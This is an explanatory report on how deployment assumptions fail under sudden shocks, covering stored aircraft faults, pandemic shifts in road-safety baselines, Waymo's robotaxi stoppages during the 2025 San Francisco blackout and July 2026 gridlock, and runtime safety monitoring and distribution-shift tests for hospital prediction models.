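In July 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive on older models of the Boeing 737, from the 737-300 to the 737-900ER. A valve in each engine controls air taken from the compressor, and the inside of it can corrode if the aircraft stands unused. The valve may then open normally at take-off but stick open when the pilot reduces power to descend, which can stall the compressor and make it impossible to restart the engine. Airlines had reported four single-engine shutdowns. The directive covered about 2,000 aircraft in the United States. It required an inspection before the next flight for any aircraft that had been parked for seven days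 or more and had made no more than ten flights since.

The design had not changed, and a 737 that flew every day was as safe as before. Only the assumption that the aircraft would fly regularly had failed. A twin-engined jet can fly on one engine, but months in the same damp air can corrode the valves in both. The directive warned that this corrosion could cause both engines to lose power, which is a common-cause failure.

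The European Union Aviation Safety Agency described a related problem in a safety bulletin that August. Pilots were reporting unreliable speed and altitude readings on aircraft making their first flights after storage. In most cases the tubes that measure air pressure had something inside them, often an insect nest. An airliner has several of these tubes so that the crew can compare their readings, but insects can nest in more than one while the aircraft is parked. Autopilots use the same readings, so the fault can affect the automation as well as the pilot's display.

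Some crews abandoned their take-offs and others turned back, and the consequences included delays and inspections. These events were also safety incidents, although none of the engine failures that prompted the directive led to a crash.

### A changing human baseline

In 2020, 38,824 people died on American roads, 6.8% more than in 2019, although the distance driven fell by 11%, according to final figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 to 1.34, an increase of about 21%. Deaths in crashes involving speeding rose by 17%, and deaths in crashes involving a drunk driver rose by 14%.

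An automated vehicle with a steady rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would have been 8% more dangerous than the average human driver in 2019 and 10% safer in 2020. The claim that it was "safer than human drivers" would have become true without any change to the vehicle.

No robotaxi fleet in 2020 had driven nearly far enough to compare deaths. At the human rate, two million miles would produce about 0.03 of a death. Companies therefore compare crashes or injuries, and those figures moved in the opposite direction to deaths. Police-recorded crashes fell by 22% and the number of people injured by 17%. Per mile, crashes fell by about 12% and injuries by about 7%. A vehicle with a crash rate 5% below the human rate in 2019 would have been about 8% above the human rate in 2020, even if its own rate had not changed. Some of the fall may come from police attending fewer minor crashes, which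 would be a further reason to distrust the comparison.

A company could therefore have used 2020 data to support or reject the same safety claim, depending on the outcome it counted. A better method would be to choose the outcome in advance and compare automated vehicles with human drivers on the same streets in the same months. Official data are published too late for this, as the final national figures for 2020 appeared only in March 2022. They also average across all American roads, including rural highways where no robotaxi operated.

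The pandemic also interrupted the road tests that might have shown how automated vehicles coped with the changed conditions. California treated the companies as non-essential businesses, so they stopped testing in March 2020 and resumed at different paces. Tan (2022), in *Pandemic effects to autonomous vehicles test operations in California*, followed 22 of them. They drove 2.75 million autonomous miles in the year to November 2019 and 1.96 million in the following year, a fall of 29% after several years of growth. Waymo's mileage fell by 57% and Cruise's by 7%.

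Tan also compared collisions in which another driver hit a test vehicle and was at fault, over the 439 days before and the 439 days after California's restrictions began. The other driver rear-ended the test vehicle in 32 of 77 of these collisions (42%) before the restrictions and 20 of 28 (71%) after. Tan attributes this increase to changes in how people drove and suggests that some automated vehicles need to adapt better to such changes.

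The rear-end share rose mainly because other kinds of collision became much rarer, perhaps because there was less traffic to turn across or merge with. Rear-end collisions fell from 32 to 20, while all others fell from 45 to 8. The fall in rear-end collisions was roughly proportional to the fall in mileage, so their rate per mile may hardly have changed, although the mileage figures cover a slightly different period. The higher share therefore does not show that the vehicles had become more likely to be hit from behind.

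### How much of this evidence concerns safety

| System | Assumption that failed | Documented effect | Kind of consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | The camera sees a whole face | Best error up from 0.3% to about 5% | Inconvenience, with some infection risk |
| YouTube moderation | Reviewers check flagged videos | 161,000 videos restored in a quarter | Cost to video-makers |
| Instagram moderation | Reviewers judge self-injury posts | 79% fewer actions | Possible harm, not measured |
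| Electricity forecasts | Demand follows weather and calendar | French demand 5.6 gigawatts lower | Mostly cost |
| Bank models | Customers behave as they did before | Over a third of banks reported worse performance | Probably cost, not measured |
| Stored aircraft | Aircraft fly regularly | Four engine shutdowns and unreliable readings | Safety incidents and cost |
| Automated vehicles | Human risk per mile is steady | Human deaths per mile up 21% | Misleading comparison |

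Most of these numbers measure how well a service worked, and only the aircraft reports record dangerous failures of equipment. The figures also include road deaths, but human drivers caused nearly all of them. The other systems may still have caused harm that no one recorded. YouTube counts removals because it publishes a quarterly report on them, and a power company measures forecasting errors because they cost it money. Neither has a similar reason to track what happened to the people affected.

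Aviation has a long-established system for reporting faults, including those that injure nobody. After only four engine shutdowns, the regulator identified a shared cause and ordered inspections before an aircraft lost both engines. Social networks and banks had no comparable duty to report that a safeguard had stopped working, so four serious failures at one of them in spring 2020 could easily have gone unrecorded.

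## The San Francisco blackout: robotaxis and an overloaded human backup

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, where some blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, later asked about the day. Waymo (2026) gave a detailed account at the end of January, and the city gave its own two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments.

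### The afternoon and evening

Some traffic lights were already dark at noon. According to Waymo, its vehicles had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. But according to the city, firefighters who went to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that more crews could get in. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling vehicles back to its depot because its own buildings had lost power.

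At about 5 p.m., the vehicles' requests for help from remote assistants rose well above usual, and the assistants took longer to answer. The worst delays on record occurred in the next hour. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report how the delay affected the patient.

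At 5:32 p.m. the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked the street in front of another crew. At 5:53, a dispatcher who had called the hotline was still on hold.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its vehicles to park or return to the depot, but the city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. People may have reported some stoppages late, but vehicles returning to the depot also still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

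Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The dispatchers had little time to spare, since they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis, compared with an average of 2,785.

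### Counting the stoppages

Waymo had 829 vehicles in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Together they had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. About 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles and that first responders had moved two. The city has records of at least four incidents in which its crews moved a Waymo vehicle.

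The 1,593 stoppages involved 829 vehicles, an average of nearly two each. Some later summaries mistakenly reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is impossible because Waymo had only about 1,000 in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The city counted 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The count is probably too low because it leaves out complaints that gave no location, and because transit staff told their control centre about more incidents than anyone wrote down.

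Waymo's count, by contrast, is too broad to measure the harm, because it includes stops caused by other drivers or ordinary congestion. It also gives a two-minute stop the same weight as a two-hour one. SFMTA accepts that it can be hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout, which would have caused traffic jams anyway.

The vehicles could usually handle a dark traffic light. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings, so a test of one vehicle at one dark signal would probably have gone well.

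### Why the queue grew

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a vehicle sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited in place until someone answered. Waymo says it made this rule out of caution during its early deployment. The rule had worked in smaller outages, and the company had not yet adjusted it to its current fleet size.

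Such a rule puts little strain on the assistants when a few vehicles meet a few dark traffic lights. But the number of requests grows with the size of both the fleet and the outage, and both were large on 20 December. In March 2026 Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or about one for every 43.

In an invented example, 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 a minute. They can keep up with 35 requests a minute, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a vehicle that sends a new one waits 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

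This sharp threshold could explain why Waymo saw no serious problem at noon and a severe one at 5 p.m. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, gave the city's supervisors a similar explanation at a March hearing. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said requests built up into the evening as vehicles met more and more dark junctions.

The 15-minute figure assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. The rate would fall, because waiting vehicles don't reach new junctions. If 900 vehicles each ask for help once every 15 minutes while moving, they send 60 requests a minute when all of them are moving. Once 300 are waiting, the other 600 send only 40 a minute, which the assistants can just keep up with. The queue stops growing and the wait levels off at seven and a half minutes, with a third of the fleet standing still. A manager who watched only the number of requests answered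 per minute would see a steady 40 and might think the worst was over.

Stalled vehicles also push the number of requests back up, because a robotaxi that comes up behind one may need help to get round it. If each waiting vehicle causes one extra request every 30 minutes, the queue in the example levels off at 600 vehicles instead of 300, and the wait is 15 minutes again. If each causes one every 15 minutes, the two effects cancel out and the queue keeps growing until hardly anything is moving. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives request rates, so it is unclear which case was closer to what happened.

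The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, points in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* to pictures from that Saturday of some robotaxis blocking others. If an assistant clears the third vehicle in a line before the first, the third still can't move and may have to request help again later. Smith suspects that companies treat each vehicle as a separate problem, so that poor handling of the queue adds to the delay caused by a shortage of staff.

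Smith wrote most of this before Waymo had explained the backlog, and offered it as one possibility among several. Waymo's explanation fits the evidence better than another of Smith's possibilities, that the vehicles had lost contact with the assistants altogether. That was plausible because the blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and poor reception may have slowed some replies. But most of the stopped vehicles eventually drove on, which suggests that many could still get an answer.

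### Which assumptions failed

The table below is reconstructed from the events of the day, not from a published Waymo safety case. Waymo's engineers may have considered some of these conditions and judged the risk acceptable.

| Probable deployment assumption | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few traffic lights are dark at once | Pattern of use | About a third of the city lost power |
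| Vehicles need help at different times | Human backup | Many asked during the same hour |
| A vehicle can wait at a junction without doing much harm | Physical surroundings | Waiting vehicles blocked buses and emergency crews |
| The depot has power when vehicles need to return | Infrastructure | Waymo's buildings lost power by about 3 p.m. |
| Waymo answers first responders quickly | Human backup | One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line |
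| Emergency crews have time to move a stalled vehicle | Human backup | The fire department had 58% more calls than usual |
| The power company's repair estimates are reliable | Infrastructure | The estimates were too optimistic |

One fire undermined all seven, which makes this a common-cause failure. To suspend operations and get its vehicles off the streets safely, Waymo needed some of the same things it needed to run the service: vehicles that could cross dark junctions, assistants with time to help them and a working depot.

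Waymo also needed to decide early enough whether to cancel trips. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that the company did not cancel them at once because its practice is to get riders to their destinations. That practice is good for riders in ordinary conditions, but during the blackout it kept vehicles on the road for most of an hour after the requests had surged.

The assumption that first responders could reach Waymo quickly through its hotline had already failed once. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The mayor had to send a text message then as well. Anyone reviewing a safety case that summer would have had a specific reason to doubt the assumption.

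Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, was more worried about where the assistants work. Some are in the Philippines, and others are in Arizona and Michigan. Jain replied that their location had made no difference. This is believable for the blackout, since the fire in San Francisco could not have cut power to their offices. An assistant in the city might know the streets better but could have lost power too.

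### When a stopped vehicle counts as safe

A robotaxi parked at the kerb has clearly reached a minimal risk condition, but it is much less clear that one waiting in the middle of a junction has.

The answer affects how the industry classifies these vehicles. Under J3016, the engineering standard for levels of driving automation, a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a person to take over, while a level 3 system may rely on one. Smith argues that Waymo's vehicles belong in level 4 if they keep moving safely or reach such a condition while they wait for help. If they pause in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. For four years, Smith has been asking for J3016 to set a minimum for how safe a minimal risk condition must be.

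A floor would help, but it would be hard to write one for a single vehicle. A robotaxi that pauses in its lane for 30 seconds does little harm on an ordinary day, as with the stops for rare snow in the UL 4600 example. On 20 December the pauses lasted longer, and each was more dangerous because many other vehicles were also pausing on nearby streets.

Waiting may still have been the safest choice for the people in and around each Waymo vehicle, because a robotaxi that guesses wrong at a busy, dark junction can hit someone. Most of the harm from waiting falls on people further away, such as a patient who needs an ambulance.

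Crash rate comparisons don't count harm from obstruction. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives said its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure can be right even though a Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, because no crash took place. A safety case based mainly on that figure would need a separate claim about obstruction, with its own evidence.

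Smith disputes that the blackout was unforeseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and for overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee also recommended planning for emergencies. The city wants regulators to require such plans, scaled to fleet size, and to make companies test them in exercises with local agencies. SFMTA is most concerned about a larger fleet in a larger disaster, such as an earthquake that starts fires and closes roads.

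### Waymo's repairs

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes to how it handles dark traffic signals. A sudden rise in requests for remote assistance at these signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. Jain said that vehicles in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

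Reducing the number of requests is probably a better remedy than hiring alone. In the invented example, the company would need ten more assistants to keep up with 60 requests a minute, and those ten would have little to do on most days. If the vehicles sent half as many requests, the original 20 assistants could handle the remaining 30 a minute.

Dropping the confirmation removes a safeguard, because no human checks the decision if a vehicle misjudges a dark junction. How much this matters depends on how often assistants used to tell a vehicle to wait when it was about to go, and Waymo doesn't give that figure in either account. If this almost never happened, the company has lost very little by dropping the check. Otherwise it has accepted some risk of a crash in return for less delay, and its safety case should include evidence that the exchange is worthwhile.

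Waymo also told the supervisors about extra training for hotline staff, a system for prioritizing problems, and better staffing during major incidents. Cooper took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and called the delay in contacting the city unacceptable. But Cooper could not say how many people the company had added, and would not commit to linking the fire department's "avoid the area" messages to the vehicles' software. The hotline needs the most improvement, since a state law due to take effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

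### The dispute over data

Outsiders can't judge these repairs properly without knowing where the vehicles stopped and for how long. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that when state officials asked in January for the number of stoppages, Waymo's representative declined to give it, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company voluntarily published the totals, but maintained that similar data in its regular reports are confidential.

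The city still did not have the times and locations of the stalls. SFMTA argues that it needs them for disaster planning, for example to see whether vehicles tend to stall near a robotaxi depot that is close to an important emergency site. At the March hearing, the company again declined to say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Waymo objects that the raw count is misleading because an expert would have to review each stoppage to tell whether the vehicle needed help. That is a fair warning about the total but a weak reason to keep the details from emergency planners. SFMTA has offered to review the data jointly, which would deal with the problem. Waymo's position was also awkward because it told the regulator in its January filing that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding needed to address,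 while asking the public to accept that it had fixed the cause.

### The fireworks of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to the northern edge of San Francisco to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) describes more than 30 Waymos stuck in a parking area and others in a long line on a connecting road in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. Some ran out of charge while idling in traffic and needed a tow truck, but Waymo would not say how many.

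The robotaxis were only part of the problem. The crowd was larger than the city had planned for, the bridge was closed, and the transport agency apologised for its own delays. Uber told the supervisors that a few Waymos had blocked key roads. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that, according to Uber's data, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were travelling at 10 miles per hour or less by 9 p.m., about twice the share during a busy air show the previous October. Uber competes with Waymo, and this figure does not show who caused the slow traffic.

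The evening was a poor test of the winter repairs, because marking a region as having a blackout does not help with a crowd. An exercise with simulated dark signals, of the kind the city had asked for, would test them better and could be run without waiting for another fire.

The July 4 gridlock put some pressure on the human backup. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has studied automated vehicles for more than 20 years, told ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 vehicles at once. Many people in the area also reported losing mobile service, which could have cut vehicles off from help. But it is uncertain how much the assistants could have done, because a robotaxi behind a solid line of cars is stuck no matter how quickly someone answers.

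The flat batteries exposed an assumption that had not been prominent in December, that a vehicle will reach a charger before its battery runs down. An hours-long jam makes this false for many vehicles at once, and those vehicles cannot move when the road clears. In a letter to the state, the mayor cited reports that the manual controls for emergency crews, the last fallback, had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

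The Independence Day fireworks were a less sudden change than the blackout because they were scheduled, which gave Waymo and the city time to prepare. SFCTA's *Executive Director's Report* (2026) repeats the mayor's complaint that Waymo's vehicles obstructed traffic despite advance coordination. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that for Fleet Week, a naval festival that October, officials simply kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of the Presidio and much of the waterfront. The city already did this for some other large events, but had never done it for Fleet Week.

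Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that such bans can work in the short term but not permanently, because cleaners still have to get home at night and hospital technicians still have to get to work. Bans also work only if the city knows in advance when and where to impose them. The city had no warning of the outage on 20 December, and hundreds of robotaxis were already in the affected area by the time anyone could have closed it to them.

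## Detecting that an assumption has failed

After the December blackout, Waymo added an alert to notify staff when requests for help at dark traffic lights suddenly rise. The alert checks the deployment's assumption that vehicles need help at different times. On the day of the blackout, some lights were dark by noon, but requests did not surge until about 5 p.m. Counting dark lights could therefore have alerted the company hours earlier than counting requests.

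### Turning an assumption into a monitor

UL 4600 calls this kind of measurement a safety performance indicator (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric that is calculated from real measurements and compared with a threshold to support or undermine a particular claim in the safety case. How smoothly a robotaxi corners is usually not an SPI, because it may have nothing to do with crashes. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses becomes an SPI only after someone has worked out how many misses the rest of the vehicle can make up for.

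Denney and Pai also include the exposure, the amount of use over which an indicator is measured. One indicator for their taxiing aircraft allows one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. That is a reasonable long-term check on a design, but a shock will be over long before a million operations have taken place.

Overruns and crashes are lagging indicators, because they record harm that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as an unexpected rise in the use of a backup system, can give a warning before anyone is hurt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600.

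The most direct leading indicator measures the assumption itself. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated delivery robot whose proof of safety assumes a maximum speed for moving obstacles. If an obstacle moves faster, the robot may brake too late. A monitor compares the speeds the robot observes with the assumed maximum, so it can detect that the assumption is wrong before a collision occurs. The robot then goes into a safe state.

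### Starting from what could defeat a claim

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes using the safety case to work out what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data is available. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the safety case, engineers ask what could defeat it in operation. They write the answer down as a "challenge claim" and describe the counter-evidence that would support the challenge claim. They then decide what to monitor, how to judge the readings and what value should trigger a response.

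In an example from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, a vehicle's safety case claims that its object detector meets a safety requirement. That claim is open to challenge if the detector performs worse on the road than it did in tests, so a monitor counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet and triggers when the rate reaches 10% above the test result. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine monitors for this part of the safety case. Several need no new sensor, such as the checks for unapproved software and for cameras that haven't been calibrated in more than six months.

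The pedestrian monitor is hard to build because a vehicle cannot count the people it failed to detect. Another sensor or a person reviewing recordings has to count them, and the review may take days.

The same method works for the hypothetical hospital with the early-warning tool. Suppose it has 300 patients on its adult wards and three shifts a day. The usual nine flags a shift then come to 27 a day, or 9% of patients. The thresholds below are also invented.

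| Part of the safety case | What could defeat it | What to measure | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the test records | A new disease fills the wards | Share of patients flagged each day | 14% | Doctor responsible for the tool |
| A nurse sees each flagged patient within 30 minutes | More flags than two nurses can answer | Flags per shift | More than 15 | Head of the outreach team |
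| The tool flags at least 80% of patients who go on to need intensive care | Nurses take readings less often | Longest gap between readings | 6 hours | Nurse in charge of the ward |
| Network interruptions last less than an hour | A long power cut | Minutes since the last reading arrived | 20 | Computer staff on duty |

Ratiu and colleagues follow UL 4600 and treat a crossed threshold as showing that the claim is false, while Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat it as a reason to investigate, which may find that the claim still holds. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, the detector had comfortably exceeded its requirement in tests, so a fleet that misses 10% more pedestrians may still meet it. Setting the threshold so that it is crossed before the requirement is breached is better preparation for a shock, because it leaves some time to act. On either view, it is unsafe to conclude that a claim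 is true because no threshold has been crossed, since the claim can be false while every indicator attached to it looks normal.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the indicators work. One that is especially useful in a shock tracks whether an indicator crosses its threshold again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach. If it does, the safety team is overloaded and should take emergency measures without waiting for the analysis. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated this early proposal in practice.

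### Signposts

RAND, an American research institute, developed a related method for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presents it as a planning tool for very uncertain times. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and choose "signposts", which are events that would show that an assumption is failing or likely to fail. Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of a dinner planned outdoors, where the signpost is a forecast of evening rain. The hosts can then postpone the dinner or move it inside before it rains.

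Nancy Leveson adapted the method for engineers. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) recommends recording the assumption behind each indicator, how and when to check that assumption, and what to do if it has failed. People should agree on the response in advance, because managers under pressure tend to explain warnings away. For the same reason, Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, instead of managers who also have to meet a budget or deadline.

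Leveson illustrates neglected warnings with the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas release in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Someone had switched off the refrigeration for a dangerous chemical, probably to save money. Staff then raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

Leveson would choose what to monitor by asking whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is, because such estimates can be very wrong. Boeing had estimated that its 787 would have one serious battery failure in ten million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000. Almost any assumption could fail, though, so this rule produces a long list. NASA was collecting 600 safety measurements a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped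 to predict the accident. Leveson would address this by linking every indicator to an assumption and ranking it by how severe the harm could be.

There is modest evidence that this approach finds useful things to watch. Leveson cites a trial at a drinking-water plant where a method built on the same accident model produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff. Managers considered 14 important enough to adopt. The trial measured managers' opinions of the signs, which are weaker evidence than a record of accidents predicted.

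### Comparing new data with old

A hospital can count flags without special statistics. But a model may have dozens of inputs, and several standard tests can check whether they have changed. The simplest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks one input at a time.

Suppose the hospital compares the ages of 10,000 past patients with those of its present 300. For each age x, let F₁(x) be the share of past patients aged x or younger, and F₂(x) the same share among present patients. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

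D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a change in patients' ages. For each age, it compares the share of past patients below that age with the share of present patients below it, and D is the largest difference. If the age distribution hasn't changed, D will exceed about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) only 5% of the time, where n and m are the numbers of past and present patients. Suppose that limit is 0.08. If 40% of past patients were under 65 but only 30% of present ones are, D is at least 0.10 and the test reports a shift.

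With many inputs, this test either raises false alarms or misses real changes. For a model with 91 inputs, it would give four or five false alarms each time the hospital ran it at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by 91 solves that problem but raises the limit to about 0.12, so the test no longer detects the change in ages. The test also misses changes in how inputs combine. If fever and low oxygen are each as common as before but now occur in the same patients, both comparisons look normal.

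Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patient records. It needs a measure of similarity, called a kernel. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two patients' records, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows. Identical patients score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The statistic is

MMD² = (average similarity between two old patients) + (average similarity between two new patients) − 2 × (average similarity between an old patient and a new one)

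If old and new patients come from the same population, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.29, the result is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. To check whether 0.06 is unusual, the analyst pools all the patients, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the result. If 10 of 1,000 random splits give 0.06 or more, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

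MMD can detect changes in combinations of inputs, but the result depends on the choice of σ, and it can miss a real change in two inputs when the other 89 stay the same. It also doesn't identify which inputs changed or whether the change is harmful.

### Testing the model's outputs

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by comparing the model's outputs instead of its inputs. One output per patient is easier to test than 91 inputs, and a change in an input that the model barely uses will hardly affect the output.

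If only the prevalence of a condition has changed, the outputs can even show by how much. A model with sensitivity s and false positive rate f flags a share a = sπ + f(1 − π) of patients when the prevalence is π. Rearranging gives

π = (a − f) / (s − f)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a flag rate of 12.5% implies a prevalence of 10%. If the flag rate rises to 20%, the implied prevalence is 20%. The hospital can calculate this without knowing any patient's outcome.

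The formula is correct only if sick and healthy patients still produce the same readings as before. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new virus makes the readings of otherwise healthy patients look feverish, raising the false positive rate to 13.3%. The flag rate is again 20%. The outputs alone cannot show whether twice as many patients are in danger or nurses are answering far more false alarms. There was the same uncertainty about Michigan's sepsis alerts.

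Concept shift is harder to detect because all of these tests can miss it. When the same readings start to lead to a different outcome, the inputs can look exactly as they did before, and so can the outputs of a fixed model. D, MMD² and the flag rate then stay the same, even if twice as many patients with those readings are dying. The change would show only in the outcomes, which may take weeks to arrive.

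A hospital can get some labels sooner by asking doctors to review a sample of cases each day. If 64% of flags are normally correct, 32 of 50 reviewed flags should be correct, with a standard error of 3.4. A day with only 20 correct flags would stand out. Missed patients are much harder to find this way. With a prevalence of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%, about 2% of unflagged patients have the condition, so a review of 50 unflagged patients would typically find one missed case.

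### The Toronto study

Subasri and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, from 2010 to August 2020. Their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To choose a method, they altered records, for example by adding random noise, and checked which test best detected the changes. The best method was to apply maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to a model's outputs.

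A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier records showed no shift, but a 14-day window moved forward a day at a time showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The longer comparison probably diluted a short, sharp change with data from calmer months.

The monitor also detected some changes in laboratory practice but not others. The researchers found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, the monitor detected changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests. These changes lowered the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12.

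The researchers then retrained the model whenever the monitor found a shift, and this worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best settings used records from the previous 60 days, allowed one update every 120 days and tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time. The researchers appear to have tuned these settings on the same 18 months of data they used to judge the results, so a hospital that had to choose its settings beforehand might get worse results.

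The study's comparison with a model that nobody updated is harder to believe. It reports that shift-triggered updating raised the AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the study's AUROCs for individual groups of diagnoses, on test data from 2019 and 2020, range from 0.75 to 0.87. The model's performance could have collapsed for a few weeks, but the hospital models in Munich and Southampton lost only about 0.03 to 0.05 in the first wave. A misplaced decimal point would fit the other results better, though that is a guess. The study is fair evidence that updating helped, but the 0.44 figure is too doubtful to use in a safety case.

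### How large a change stands out

For a sudden shock, a plain daily count may give a faster warning than the Toronto method. A hospital with 300 patients who stay for a week on average admits about 43 a day, so it would take more than three weeks to collect 1,000 stays. A 14-day average is quicker, but if the flag rate jumps from 9% to 15%, the average reaches only 10.3% after three days.

On a single day, chance alone makes the rate vary. If the normal rate is p and there are n patients, one standard error is

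√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.09 × 0.91/300) = 0.0165

or about 1.65 percentage points. A day at 15% is therefore (15 − 9)/1.65 = 3.6 standard errors above normal. That is 45 flagged patients instead of 27, and chance would very rarely produce it. On a ward of 30 patients the standard error is 5.2 points, and the same 15% would be unremarkable.

The threshold determines how many warnings are false. The table is based on the assumptions that the normal rate is steady and that patients are independent of one another.

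| Raise the alarm at | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a rise to 15% on a given day | Chance of catching a rise to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 flagged patients (about 2 standard errors) | About 12 | 92% | 25% |
| 42 flagged patients (about 3 standard errors) | About 1 | 71% | 6% |

Twelve false alarms a year may be acceptable for one monitor, but a hospital with 20 monitors would get about 240. Staff would soon tire of them, as nurses do of an overactive sepsis alarm. A sensible compromise is to set two thresholds, so that 37 flags prompt someone to look at the wards and 42 prompt a decision about the tool.

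Many patients stay from one day to the next, so the daily counts are not independent. If Monday's count is high by chance, Tuesday's probably will be too, so two high days in a row are much weaker evidence than they seem. Over two weeks the hospital collects 4,200 daily patient records, but with an average stay of a week, these come from only about 900 people. Treating the records as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points, when a more realistic figure, based on 900 people, is 0.95.

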